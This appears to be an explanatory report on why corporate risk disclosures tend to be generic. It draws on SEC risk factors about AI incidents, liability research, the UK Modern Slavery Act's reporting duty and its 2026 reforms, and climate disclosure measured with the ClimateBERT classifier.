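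This is close to the test that Brown and Tucker's work suggests, which is to be suspicious of text that barely changes after a significant event. But many of the incidents were probably not significant to the companies involved. Five very large companies account for 76% of them, and a misleading AI-generated image in Google's search results makes little difference to Alphabet's revenue. SEC rules require companies to disclose what matters to investors, so an unchanged passage may be legal and even reasonable.

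Companies now warn about more types of AI harm. In 2022, 68% of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company didn't disclose before or after the incident. By the first half of 2026, this had fallen to 26%. Some of the improvement may come from vague warnings, which can cover almost any incident. When Allmendinger and colleagues checked a sample of their matches between incidents and disclosures, almost half of the valid ones relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

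### How the AI record compares with Covid-19

Choi and colleagues looked for copying between companies in Covid-19 disclosures, while Jaworski and Sutton checked whether companies described particular AI risks and responses. Standardised and non-specific wording are only weakly related in US risk factors, so Jaworski and Sutton's British figures don't show that companies copied their AI warnings from one another.

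The two risks have also developed differently. Many Covid-19 warnings became visibly outdated as the pandemic passed. A general warning about AI from 2023 is still true in 2026, since AI has become more capable and more widely used. Such a warning may never go out of date, because it contains no details that could turn out to be wrong. The lack of visible drift in AI disclosures is therefore only weak evidence of their quality.

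If AI developers behave the same way, later ones may copy the first safety frameworks, and few will revise their own unless prompted. This is an inference from corporate reporting, and it may not hold because frameworks are longer and more technical than risk factor disclosures.

The D&O Diary, a blog about the liability of company directors, is more optimistic. It argues that cybersecurity disclosures became broader and more specific as they matured, and that AI disclosures could follow. The British figures show no sign of this so far, but they cover only three years. A new provision of the UK's corporate governance code, which applies to financial years beginning in 2026 or later, may also help. It calls for boards to declare whether the company's most important internal controls worked. Jaworski and Sutton think this could lead companies to write more concretely about their controls on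 AI, although the provision does not directly require specific risk disclosures.

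## Why do companies write generic disclosures?

Companies have written mostly in general terms about Covid-19, AI and their older risks. A vague warning tends to do better in court than a specific one, reveals less to rivals and is easy to copy, and few readers hold its vagueness against the company. For these reasons, the well-known economic argument that good companies will want to be candid does not hold for prose about risk. The evidence is strongest for the legal reason, though most of it is correlational.

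### The unravelling argument

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of an argument that companies will reveal their quality even if no law requires it. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) explains the reasoning.

Suppose five companies sell products whose quality ranges from 1 to 5. Each company knows its own quality, but buyers know only the range. If all five stay silent, buyers assume the average, which is 3. The companies at 4 and 5 would do better by proving their quality, so they disclose it. The remaining companies now average 2, which gives the company at 3 a reason to disclose. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the company at 2 discloses as well. Only the company at 1 stays silent, and buyers correctly infer that its quality is the lowest.

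Economists call this process unravelling. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, reviewed research on healthcare, education and finance and concluded that it often does not occur. If it worked reliably, governments would only have to make sure that claims were true and easy to check. According to lecture notes from the Kellogg School of Management, the argument for unravelling relies on strong assumptions. Most of those assumptions fit prose about risk poorly.

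| Assumption | Does it hold for risk disclosures? |
|---|---|
| The company knows its own quality | Partly, since a company may have only a rough idea of its risks |
| Readers can check what it discloses | Only if it gives details |
| It must disclose exactly or stay silent | No, it can be vague |
| Disclosure costs little | No, details can help rivals and people who sue |
| Readers notice silence and assume the worst | Rarely, since every company publishes something |

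The mandate helps explain the last row. When risk factors were voluntary, investors could at least see which companies had left them out. Now almost every large company files several thousand words of them, so a company that wants to reveal nothing can file a long section of generic text.

### Cheap talk

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check. Companies with excellent security and companies with terrible security can both write "we take security seriously", so both will, and readers learn nothing from the statement. Dranove and Jin define disclosure as covering only information that someone can independently verify, which excludes such statements. Researchers have built an index of cheap talk in companies' climate reporting.

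Generic risk warnings are a slightly odd form of cheap talk because they warn investors about the company, whereas cheap talk usually flatters it. "We may lose key staff" is true of every employer, so nobody could show that it was false. Such a warning takes almost no effort to write and may help the company a lot in court.

### Liability

In 1995 the US Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act because it worried that lawsuits were discouraging managers from publishing forecasts. The Act protects a company from liability for a mistaken forecast if the company also gave investors "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. This safe harbour is valuable because a judge can dismiss the case before the company has to hand over evidence, which is expensive. Since 2005 companies have given these warnings mainly in their risk factors, so the same text has to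 inform investors and help defend the company if they sue.

A congressional report on the Act said that boilerplate would not be enough, but Congress never defined a meaningful warning. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, by Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu, compares judges' rulings in 144 lawsuits from 2006 to 2015 with the risk factors in the companies' annual reports. Judges were 13.7% less likely to find warnings inadequate at the 75th percentile for vagueness than at the 25th, and 7.6% less likely for the same difference in length. Standardised wording made no clear difference to the rulings.

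The judges' stated reasons help explain this result. Their most common reason for rejecting a company's warnings was that the company had left out an important risk, and vague warnings leave out less. A warning about a closure at Norvik's factory in Bergen does not cover a strike at the port, but a warning about "any disruption" covers both. Some judges also treated length as a sign of substance. One noted approvingly that Motorola's risk factors ran to more than eight pages.

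The legal disadvantage seems to come mainly from naming people, places and organisations, less from giving figures. Hope and colleagues found that sums of money and dates were the details that mattered most to investors. If both results hold, companies could publish much of what investors find useful at little extra legal risk. Cazier and colleagues mention the legal result only briefly, though, so it needs more testing.

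SEC staff seem to favour a different kind of boilerplate, which is wording common within an industry. In a sample of 33,725 annual reports, companies were less likely to receive a comment letter about their risk factors if their wording resembled that of others in the same industry. SEC reviewers specialise by industry, so text that looks normal for the industry may attract less attention. But the effect was small, with a difference of about 0.5% between the 25th and 75th percentiles of similarity, and phrases common to companies in every industry made no difference.

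These findings don't prove that vague wording causes better outcomes. A company may name a supplier because it already has trouble with that supplier, and the judge may be reacting to the trouble rather than to the wording. The court sample is also small and includes only companies that shareholders had already sued.

*Essays on Risk Factor Disclosures* (Marwaha, 2023) partly avoids this problem by measuring litigation risk from the make-up of the courts, which companies have little control over. It uses the chance that judges appointed by Democratic presidents will dominate a randomly chosen three-judge appeal panel, because earlier research linked such judges to worse results for companies. Companies wrote more complex risk factors where that chance was higher. More complex text also went with a wider gap between the buying and selling prices of a company's shares, which suggests that some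 investors understood the company better than others. This is evidence that liability makes risk factors harder to use, but not that it makes them vaguer, because complex text can still be specific.

Courts do not always accept generic warnings. Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* calls it settled law that a warning gives inadequate protection if it would apply to any company. In a case over a merger involving M&T Bank, described by the law firm Faruqi & Faruqi, a federal appeals court said the bank had a duty to disclose "more than generic information" about a coming regulatory review. Today's General Counsel's *Clarifying the Legal Standard for Risk Factor Disclosures* reports a growing number of lawsuits against companies that warned something might happen when it already had. Courts disagree about when companies must disclose such past events, so vague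 warnings may not keep their legal advantage.

### The cost of candour

Specific details can help people whose interests conflict with the company's. Research-intensive companies use vaguer wording, which suggests that they worry about helping rivals. When regulators ask companies for details of their cyber defences, companies similarly object that the details could help hackers. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) points out that managers may also fear harming their own careers by drawing attention to the company's weaknesses.

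Details can help plaintiffs too. Research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Disclosure* (2015) found that companies facing securities class actions were more likely to do badly in court if they had disclosed more in press releases and conference calls. These companies may have given plaintiffs more statements to attack, or may have done more wrong. But earlier research found that a company can reduce its legal risk by revealing bad news before it has to.

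A specific disclosure can also commit a company to making more of them. If it reports this year that one supplier provides 60% of its valves, investors may wonder why next year's report omits the figure. Jin and colleagues list this among economists' explanations for why unravelling fails. Another is that companies may avoid collecting information they would later be pressed to disclose. Similarly, an AI developer required to publish the results of its tests for a dangerous capability might have a reason not to run them. This is an inference from the theory, and none of these studies tested it.

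### Copying

Even a company with nothing to hide may find it easiest to reuse text that has already passed review. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told Cazier and colleagues that the firm keeps a database of companies' risk factors, which it uses to help clients draft their own. The firm also stores SEC comment letters so that it can estimate how likely a client is to receive one.

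Court rulings also encourage copying. One judge approved a company's warnings because they were "virtually identical to language approved by the Ninth Circuit", a federal appeals court. The 2021 version of *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* reports that after a court finds a company's wording adequate, others in its industry copy that wording more often, much as companies copied the first Covid-19 warnings.

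But companies copy themselves far more than they copy each other. Nelson and Pritchard measured the similarity of two texts by dividing the number of three-word phrases they shared by the number that appeared in either. A score of 1 means the texts are identical. A company's risk factors typically scored between 0.6 and 0.8 when compared with its own from the year before. Pairs of different companies averaged 0.02, although many were in unrelated industries, so close competitors probably have more in common.

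Old warnings also accumulate. Nelson and Pritchard found that companies added text when their risk of a lawsuit rose but did not remove any when it fell. SEC staff may add to the problem. Cazier and colleagues read 200 comment letters and found that staff asked companies to add a risk factor in 57 of them and to remove one in only 7.

### Readers who do not react

Unravelling also depends on readers treating silence as bad news. Jin and colleagues tested this in a laboratory game. In each of 45 rounds, a computer showed one player a secret number from 1 to 5, and that player could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The second player earned more when the guess was accurate, and the first player earned more when it was high.

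In theory, everyone with a number above 1 should report it, and guessers should treat silence as a 1. Most guessers consistently guessed too high after silence, and the other players took advantage by reporting less often than the theory predicts. A reader of risk factors has a harder task, because these guessers knew that the other player had a number and could see when that player hadn't reported it.

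Professional investors may be more sceptical than players in a laboratory, but Cohen and colleagues found that they too can overlook revealing changes in a filing. If readers don't penalise vagueness, a company gains little by being specific.

In the laboratory, one easy remedy was to tell guessers what share of players with each number had reported it. Their guesses improved, and more players reported their numbers. Telling guessers only the average of the reported numbers had no effect.

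### What the mandate changed

Nelson and Pritchard followed 181 companies with a high risk of securities class actions and 112 with a low risk from 1996 to 2010, before and after risk factors became mandatory. While disclosure was voluntary, the high-risk companies wrote more, revised their text more and used more readable language, which is the opposite of what we might expect if liability encourages vagueness. The gap narrowed after the mandate.

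| Median | High risk, 1996–2004 | High risk, 2005–2010 | Low risk, 1996–2004 | Low risk, 2005–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words about risk | 2,250 | 5,380 | 240 | 2,620 |
| Similarity with last year's text | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Years of education needed to read it | 21.4 | 21.7 | 23.0 | 20.9 |

The gap narrowed mainly because the low-risk companies caught up, which is also the explanation in the later abstract of *Carrot or Stick?* Their text grew from a paragraph or two to several pages and became easier to read. The high-risk companies' text became slightly more repetitive and slightly harder to read, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether the mandate caused these changes.

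Low-risk companies improved less at revising their text than the table suggests. They rewrote heavily in 2005 to comply with the new rule, but their similarity scores soon returned to the old level, so they seem to have gone back to copying the previous year's text.

Nelson and Pritchard also checked whether companies that wrote more about risk turned out to be riskier. Before the mandate, high-risk companies with longer sections went on to have more volatile share prices and shares that moved more with the market. Among low-risk companies, longer sections were associated with slightly lower volatility. After the mandate, longer sections were associated with higher volatility in both groups. For high-risk companies, the link with volatility strengthened, but the link with market movements was no longer statistically significant. The mandate therefore seems to have made low-risk companies'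 disclosures more informative about volatility, with only weak signs that it made high-risk companies' disclosures less informative.

However, the study did not measure specificity. Dyer and colleagues found that the least volatile companies responded to the mandate with especially generic text, so "raising the bottom" may mean moving from almost nothing to several vague pages. Nelson and Pritchard count a longer section as better, while Cazier and colleagues treat length as part of the problem. Both sets of findings make sense if the threat of lawsuits encourages companies to mention more risks but say little about each.

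### When a specific sentence becomes the cheaper choice

An invented example shows how these costs combine. A company must choose between two warnings, "We depend on key suppliers" and "We buy 80% of our valves from Norvik in Bergen". It has a 2% chance of a shareholder lawsuit, close to the average in Nelson and Pritchard's estimates. If it is sued, the judge has a 30% chance of rejecting the generic warning and a 44% chance of rejecting the specific one, a gap loosely based on Cazier and colleagues' result. Losing the safe harbour would cost the company $10 million.

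expected legal cost = chance of a lawsuit × chance that the judge rejects the warning × cost of losing the safe harbour

This gives 0.02 × 0.30 × $10 million = $60,000 for the generic sentence and $88,000 for the specific one. Either sentence also has a 5% chance of drawing an SEC letter that would cost $20,000 to answer.

| Expected cost, thousands of dollars | Generic | Specific |
|---|---|---|
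| Drafting and checking | 1 | 10 |
| Help to rivals | 0 | 40 |
| Lawsuits | 60 | 88 |
| SEC letters | 1 | 1 |
| Benefit from better-informed investors | 0 | −20 |
| Total | 62 | 119 |

The generic sentence costs $57,000 less. The next table shows the totals under different rules for this company and for one with only a 0.2% chance of a lawsuit.

| Rule | Generic, 2% risk | Specific, 2% risk | Generic, 0.2% risk | Specific, 0.2% risk |
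|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 62 | 119 | 8 | 40 |
| The SEC questions every generic sentence | 81 | 119 | 27 | 40 |
| Companies get complete protection from lawsuits | 2 | 31 | 2 | 31 |
| Judges reject 80% of generic warnings and 20% of specific ones | 162 | 71 | 18 | 35 |
| A regulator fines one generic sentence in five $300,000 | 122 | 119 | 68 | 40 |

The first company would switch to the specific sentence if judges were about 15 percentage points more likely to reject the generic sentence than the specific one. Leaving lawsuits aside, the specific sentence costs $29,000 more, and each percentage point of difference in the rejection rates is worth $2,000. Complete protection from lawsuits would not make the company switch, because rivals could still read the supplier's name.

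Stricter judges do not change the second company's choice, because its shareholders are so unlikely to sue. The fine does change it, and is barely enough to change the first company's choice too. Letters from the SEC change neither company's choice, even if the SEC sends one for every generic sentence, because answering a letter costs less than being specific.

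## What did the UK Modern Slavery Act's reporting duty produce?

No British company has ever faced enforcement action over its modern slavery statement, so the statements are a useful test of what a disclosure duty achieves when companies have little to fear from ignoring it. In the samples researchers have examined, most companies eventually published a statement, but fewer met all the formal requirements, and most wrote little of substance. In the one industry researchers followed over time, the number of statements rose a lot but their quality barely changed.

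### What section 54 requires

Modern slavery means exploitation, such as forced labour, that people cannot refuse or leave because of threats, violence or deception. Section 54 of the Act applies to any business that supplies goods or services, operates at least partly in the UK and has an annual turnover of £36 million or more, even if it is registered abroad. Each year, the business must take four steps:

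1. It writes a statement covering its latest financial year.
2. Its board approves the statement.
3. A director signs it.
4. The business publishes it online with a prominent link from its homepage. A business without a website must send a copy to anyone who asks in writing, within 30 days.

The Act lists six topics that a statement "may" cover: the company's structure and supply chains, its policies, its due diligence (how it checks itself and its suppliers), its risks, the effectiveness of its measures, and staff training. A single sentence saying that the company has taken no steps would satisfy the law, provided that the board approved it, a director signed it and the homepage linked to it. The six-month deadline for publication appears only in government guidance.

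If a business ignores the duty, the government's only remedy is to ask the High Court for an injunction ordering the business to comply. The law firm Linklaters says in *UK government proposes mandatory disclosures and financial penalties for modern slavery reporting* that it knows of no case in which a minister has used this power. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, says there has never been any enforcement action.

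The government relied on readers instead. In its guidance on the law, *Transparency in supply chains* (2025), the Home Office says it hopes that openness towards customers, workers, trade unions and investors will start a "race to the top".

### Companies with no statement

In 2022 the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees company reporting in the UK, published a review of 100 major companies. Steve Young and Mahmoud Gad of Lancaster University led the review. One in ten of the companies had no modern slavery statement, according to the university's summary, *New research finds boardrooms must still do more to eradicate modern slavery* (2022). The law was several years old by then, and companies of this size have legal departments, so they had little excuse for not knowing about it.

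Weir, Trautrims and Smyth (2024), in *Agriculture and Modern Slavery Act Reporting*, provide better evidence on change over time. They and their predecessors at the University of Nottingham's Rights Lab reviewed every UK-registered agricultural company above the turnover threshold in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021. The sample is small, with 50 companies in 2021, but the statements ought to matter in farming because it relies on seasonal workers who are easy to replace.

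The share of these companies with a statement rose from 51% in 2017 to 89% in 2019, then fell to 80% in 2021. The drop seems to come from companies that had just grown past the £36 million threshold. They made up a fifth of the 2021 sample, and 80% of them had no statement. Many companies publish their first statement only in their second year above the threshold.

Weir and colleagues contrast this slow start with a British rule that requires companies with more than 250 staff to report the pay gap between men and women. About 87% of companies reported by the first deadline, in April 2018. For that rule, the government listed the companies covered, put a single agency in charge and threatened unlimited fines. Pay reporting is also easier, since it requires only a few statistics and not an account of a supply chain. Even so, the comparison suggests that a government can fix the problem of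 missing statements fairly easily if it wants to.

### Statements that miss a formal requirement

The Rights Lab also checked whether the agricultural companies' statements met the Act's three formal requirements.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with any statement | 51% | 67% | 89% | 80% |
| Companies with an up-to-date statement | 51% | 44% | 77% | 75% |
| Statements easy to find from the homepage | 67% | 73% | 92% | 76% |
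| Statements signed by a director | 75% | 80% | 90% | 87% |
| Statements with board approval | 50% | 40% | 54% | 68% |
| Statements that meet all three requirements | 38% | 30% | 46% | 45% |

These requirements take almost no effort to meet, yet more than half of the statements missed at least one in 2021. Board approval was the requirement missed most often throughout, although compliance with it improved after 2019. (Weir and colleagues' text describes a fall, but their figures show a rise.) Some boards may have approved a statement that didn't mention the approval.

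To find out how many companies obeyed the law in full, we can combine two of the rows:

full compliance = share of companies with a statement × share of statements that meet all three requirements

This formula gives 19% for 2017 and 41% for 2019, the same as the published figures. It gives 36% for 2021, so full compliance probably fell, at least partly because of the newcomers. Weir and colleagues report 45% for 2021, but that appears to be the share of statements that met the requirements, not the share of companies.

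### Complete statements with little in them

Weir and colleagues graded each statement from 0 to 5 on each of the six suggested topics, for a maximum of 30. On effectiveness, for example, a statement scored 0 if it contained no measures and 1 if it mentioned a measure such as the number of staff trained without giving the number. It scored 5 if it gave detailed indicators specific to modern slavery, with figures. The average total was 11.8 in 2019 and 11.9 in 2021.

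| Average score out of 5 | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Business and supply chain structure | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Policies | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Due diligence | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Risks and how the company manages them | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Effectiveness | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Staff training | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Nearly half of statements (46%) scored zero on effectiveness, the topic most useful for judging whether the other measures worked. Poor statements relied on aspirations. For example, one company's account of its due diligence began, "We strive to ensure that we, and our supply chain, act in compliance". The Rights Lab calls 12% of companies "date changers" because they republished an old statement with new dates and no other useful revision.

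Lack of money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Larger companies did not write better statements, and the only company to score 5 on effectiveness had below-average turnover for the group. Its statement gave figures for staff training, supplier checks and care for survivors, among other things.

Reporting on policies improved most, and copying may have helped. Half of the companies that published their first statement in 2021 scored 4 or 5 on this topic, possibly because they had learned from good examples. Copying made Covid-19 disclosures more generic, but it may do less harm when companies have good examples to copy and can adopt the policy along with its wording.

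The grades cover only one industry, and the set of companies changed between rounds. The graders also relied on what companies wrote about themselves, so a company that falsely claimed to have audited its suppliers would have scored well.

*Transparency in Supply Chains (TISC)*, by Pinnington, Meehan and Benstead, reports similar weaknesses. It describes an assessment of 190 statements, 95 of which appear in their published study. All came from companies that supply the British government. These companies might be expected to do better than average because they have an important customer to impress. The researchers used 42 criteria from the Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of businesses and non-governmental organisations, with indicators for basic, good and excellent answers on each of the six topics.

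Fewer than half of the companies reached even the basic level on risk, due diligence or effectiveness. The companies did better on their own structure, policies and training. Of the 95 published cases, 80 showed no meaningful openness, and 93 neither described past supply chain mapping nor mentioned plans for it.

The quoted passages vary in how much they disclose about forced labour. Whistl, a delivery company, wrote that it regularly made "appropriate checks" on its staff, such as criminal record checks and references, which have little to do with forced labour. Hewlett Packard reported signs of modern slavery at eight suppliers, including charging workers recruitment fees, and said that one had withheld passports.

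Two researchers divided the 95 statements between them, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed on a grade. That matters for borderline cases, but it seems unlikely to explain a result of 93 companies out of 95 with no mapping.

Young and Gad's review of major companies similarly found that only a third of the statements were clear and easy to read, and that many contained boilerplate. Clear writing can still be uninformative, so I put more weight on their findings about effectiveness. Only a quarter of the companies disclosed results for any performance indicator, and 12% confirmed that they had used such results to make decisions.

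### Companies that have not looked

Lawyers often make risk factors vague to avoid disclosing what the company knows. Pinnington and colleagues think the larger problem with modern slavery statements is that companies know little about their supply chains. A company can easily describe its own policies, which are on file, but finding out who picks the cotton for a supplier's supplier is expensive and may reveal something embarrassing.

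If this is right, better drafting would not help much, because the company has no specific facts to include. Pinnington and colleagues want investors and public buyers to favor companies that look for abuse and report what they did about it over companies that report no issues. They would also credit companies that admit what they don't know and commit to finding out by a certain date.

The Home Office has partly adopted this view. Its March 2025 guidance warns that businesses which find no risks "are probably not looking hard enough". It sorts suggested disclosures into two levels. The first, meant even for beginners, includes explaining what the company does not know about its supply chains. The government has also gained stronger powers to exclude suppliers from public contracts over modern slavery.

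The agricultural scores fit the hypothesis that disclosures are generic from the start better than the hypothesis that they become generic over time. Average quality was low in 2019 and stayed low, and effectiveness was already the weakest topic in 2017. If a law required AI developers to publish safety frameworks, nearly all of them might similarly soon have a document, but few of the documents would contain results. This is an inference from a different kind of disclosure, and AI developers know more about their own models than a supermarket knows about a distant farm.

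### Why the government's registry looks better

In March 2021 the government opened a voluntary registry where companies can upload their statements, and officials wrote to 15,824 organisations that year asking them to use it. Carle and Brewer (2023), in *The United Kingdom Modern Slavery Act*, analysed 30,849 entries covering 2020 to 2022 and concluded that companies' policies had become more robust after this outreach.

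However, Carle and Brewer counted companies' own answers instead of grading the statements. When a company submits an entry, it ticks "yes" or "no" for whether its statement covers each of six recommended topics. Carle and Brewer counted these ticks and how many of five optional areas the company had filled in, such as social audits and ways for workers to complain.

| Statement year | Entries | Average recommended topics, out of 6 | Average optional areas, out of 5 |
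|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8,260 | 5.50 | 1.28 |
| 2021 | 14,989 | 5.53 | 1.38 |
| 2022 | 7,600 | 5.66 | 1.44 |

The improvement is statistically significant but tiny. The year of the statement accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in recommended topics. Most of the gain came in 2022, when there was less outreach and about half as many entries. The companies that still registered may have been the more diligent ones, though some 2022 statements had not yet arrived when Carle and Brewer collected the data in January 2023.

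The sample size can also overstate the number of distinct statements. Corporate groups submitted 83% of the entries on behalf of their subsidiaries, and the registry logs each subsidiary separately, so one statement that covers thirty subsidiaries could count thirty times.

Companies look better when they tick boxes about their own statements than when someone else grades the statements. In the registry, companies claimed to cover risk assessment in 96% of entries and due diligence in 98%, but fewer than half of the government suppliers reached a basic standard on the same topics. The samples differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large probably reflects the method, since a company can truthfully tick "yes" for due diligence after writing one vague sentence about it. The lowest figure was for goals, at 71%, which is consistent with the other studies' finding that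 companies are weakest on measuring results.

Carle and Brewer also tested whether a chief executive's signature made a difference, on the theory that leaders who sign personally will want a better statement. Entries that the chief executive had approved covered about 0.05 more topics, which is too small a difference to matter. Companies that had published statements for more years also covered more topics, and this effect was somewhat larger.

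### Australia, Canada and California

Australia and Canada went further than Britain and made the content compulsory. Australia's Modern Slavery Act 2018 sets criteria that every statement must address. Companies that publish a joint statement must consult one another about it. Canada's law requires a member of the governing body to confirm by signature that the board approved the report. Canadian companies must also answer a set questionnaire and can be fined for breaking the law.

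Linklaters puts California's older supply-chain law in the same group. Carle and Brewer cite research by Birkey and colleagues (2018) that judged companies' disclosures under that law more "symbolic than substantive", so making topics compulsory did not guarantee useful disclosures there.

Australia and Canada are both dissatisfied with their current systems. *“Red tape”: Modern Slavery Act overhaul worries industry* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Australian government announced plans for civil penalties for companies that breach their existing reporting duties. The government also plans a new criminal offence of failing to prevent modern slavery. *Australian companies to face fines and criminal action* (Liu, 2026) reports that the offence would apply to companies with annual revenue of more than A$100 million. A company could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable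 steps. The Business Council of Australia objects that criminal penalties would put paperwork ahead of fixing the problem.

A US trade investigation concluded that Canada had rules against forced labour but did not enforce them effectively. The Canadian government has since introduced Bill C-35, which would replace its current regime with one that focuses on high-risk goods and traces them through supply chains.

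These reforms are only indirect evidence about the quality of the reports, because a government may toughen a law in response to trade pressure or politics, regardless of what companies have written. But if mandating the reports' content had clearly solved the problem, reformers might be less eager to add duties to act.

### The British reforms of 2026

The 2025 guidance changed the government's recommendations but not the legal requirements, which Travers Smith's *Modern Slavery Act* describes as still "both easy to fulfil and difficult to enforce". On 30 June 2026 the government introduced the Immigration and Asylum Bill, which would change several of those requirements.

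| | Current law | Bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Suggested | Compulsory |
| Company has taken no action | It can simply declare this | It must give reasons |
| Signature | A director signs | The signatory also declares the statement accurate, to the best of their knowledge and belief |
| Deadline | Six months, in guidance only | Six months, by law |
| Public authorities | Not covered | Covered above a budget threshold |
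| Sanction | Injunction | Fine of up to £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher, after a warning |

According to Pinsent Masons, the Bill would also let the government "name and shame" companies that fail to publish. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner (2026), who monitors Britain's response to modern slavery, welcomed the stronger reporting duty but called it insufficient.

These changes are well suited to dealing with companies that publish nothing or skip the formalities, because an official can quickly check for a missing statement or signature. Their effect on empty statements is harder to predict. For several topics, a company could make a full disclosure, declare that the risk does not exist, or explain why it has done nothing. A company that has never looked for forced labour might be tempted to declare that there is no risk. The accuracy declaration may deter some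 companies from doing this carelessly, but a director who knows nothing about the supply chain can honestly believe that it is free of forced labour.

Fines could make specific statements cheaper than vague ones, but only if officials treat a vague answer as a breach. The Bill leaves the details of enforcement to later regulations. Linklaters expects its practical effect to depend on how actively the government enforces the rules, and the record so far gives little reason to expect active enforcement.

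The Bill is not yet law. It passed from the House of Commons to the House of Lords on 18 November 2026, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). Browne Jacobson's *Tackling modern slavery* notes that the new rules will also need secondary legislation, so they may not apply until 2027.

The government has decided that better reporting won't be enough. On 4 November 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told Parliament that Britain's approach to forced labour was "overly reliant on voluntary action and reporting measures" (*Responsible Business Conduct*, 2026). He promised a law requiring businesses with a turnover above £350 million to identify, assess and address the risks of labour exploitation and human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains. If a company failed to meet these duties and a regulator found forced labour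 linked to its goods, the regulator could order it to withdraw them from sale in Great Britain.

Both disappointment with the statements and US trade pressure motivated the planned law. The House of Commons business committee, in *Government will legislate on forced labour in supply chains after BIST reports* (2026), notes that the US administration had cited Britain's weak safeguards to justify new tariffs. The government has promised to introduce the law when parliamentary time allows, but has not set a date.

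## Has climate-risk reporting become more informative?

Companies write more about climate change than they did in 2010, but their promises have become vaguer. A New Zealand law seems to have made companies cover more of the topics investors ask about, while early evidence from the EU is less encouraging. Rules that make companies publish emissions figures have a better record. In both Britain and the United States, emissions fell by about 8% relative to a comparison group after such a rule took effect.

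### Narratives and numbers

Some climate disclosures are narratives, in which a company describes its climate risks and what it plans to do about them. The main model for these came from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), set up by an international body of financial regulators. In 2017 the Task Force recommended that companies report under four headings: governance (who oversees climate risk), strategy (how it could affect the business), risk management (how the company finds and handles it), and metrics and targets (the figures the company uses to track it).

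The recommendations were voluntary, though some governments later made them compulsory. The Task Force disbanded in October 2023, and the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) took over monitoring companies' reports.

Other climate disclosures report greenhouse gas emissions. Companies convert each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, and report the total in tonnes. Scope 1 emissions come from a company's own boilers, furnaces and vehicles, Scope 2 from generating the electricity and heat it buys, and Scope 3 from its suppliers and customers. The TCFD's fourth heading includes emissions, so the two kinds of disclosure overlap, but a company could publicly support the TCFD's recommendations without reporting its emissions.

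### How ClimateBERT classifies a passage

Much of the research on climate narratives relies on ClimateBERT (Webersinke, Kraus and colleagues, 2021), a language model trained to classify text about climate change. Earlier researchers mostly searched for keywords, but a keyword search can't distinguish a company's "competitive environment" from the natural environment.

Webersinke and colleagues started with an existing model that had been trained on general English to predict hidden words. They continued this training on roughly two million paragraphs about climate, half from news articles and the rest from research abstracts and company reports. Finally, they trained the model on paragraphs that experts had labelled by hand, so that it could assign the same labels to new text.

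On a scale where 1 means no errors, the model scored 0.99 at deciding whether a paragraph was about climate. It scored 0.84 at deciding whether a paragraph presented climate change as a risk, an opportunity or neither, and the extra climate training had raised that score by only 0.01. Deciding whether a promise is specific is probably closer in difficulty to the second task, so small differences between companies on that measure deserve some suspicion.

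### What supporters of the TCFD disclosed

In *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, Bingler et al. (2022) used ClimateBERT to check whether companies disclosed more after endorsing the TCFD. Bingler et al. concluded that the endorsements were mostly cheap talk, and that companies chose to report mainly the items that mattered least to investors.

According to their blog post about the study, Bingler, Kraus and Leippold trained the model on more than 17,000 labelled sentences. They then applied it to six years of annual reports from over 800 TCFD supporters, starting before 2017 to provide a baseline. By 2020, the amount of TCFD-related information had risen by only about two percentage points, mostly under governance and risk management. Outside energy and utilities, companies disclosed particularly little under "strategy" and "metrics and targets". Bingler and colleagues consider these two headings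 the most important, because investors can't estimate a company's losses from a description of its governance.

The TCFD's own review had found a rise of six points, but it recorded only whether companies disclosed each item, while ClimateBERT measured how much they wrote. Many companies could have added a sentence on a new topic, which would raise the TCFD's figure but barely change ClimateBERT's.

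Auzepy, Lenz and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of TCFD Reporting*, partly disagree. They studied 3,335 reports from 188 banks that supported the TCFD, using a different language model that needs no labelled examples. Reporting rose by about four points on average, with increases under all four headings. They also object to ranking whole headings by importance, since what matters depends on the industry. For a bank, how much it lends to fossil fuel companies may matter most.

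When they used narrower topics, however, they found much the same gaps. Banks wrote least about topics like physical risks from extreme weather, lending to carbon-intensive industries, and their own emissions targets. Few banks seem to have written much about board responsibility either, which doesn't fit the idea that companies focused on governance simply because it was easy to write about. Both studies support the view that companies were selective about what they disclosed. Neither can show what the same companies would have written without the TCFD, because both followed only its supporters.

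### The cheap-talk index

In a later study, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, measured how vague companies' climate commitments were. ClimateBERT first picks out passages in which a company describes a commitment or action on climate, and then labels each one as specific or not:

cheap-talk index = non-specific climate commitments ÷ all climate commitments

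For example, "We are committed to a low-carbon future" would count as non-specific, and "We will replace the coal boiler at our Leeds plant by 2028" as specific. A company with 11 non-specific commitments out of 20 scores 0.55.

Like the specificity score, the index can't detect lies. It also measures a proportion, so a company can raise its score by adding vague promises to its report without removing any facts.

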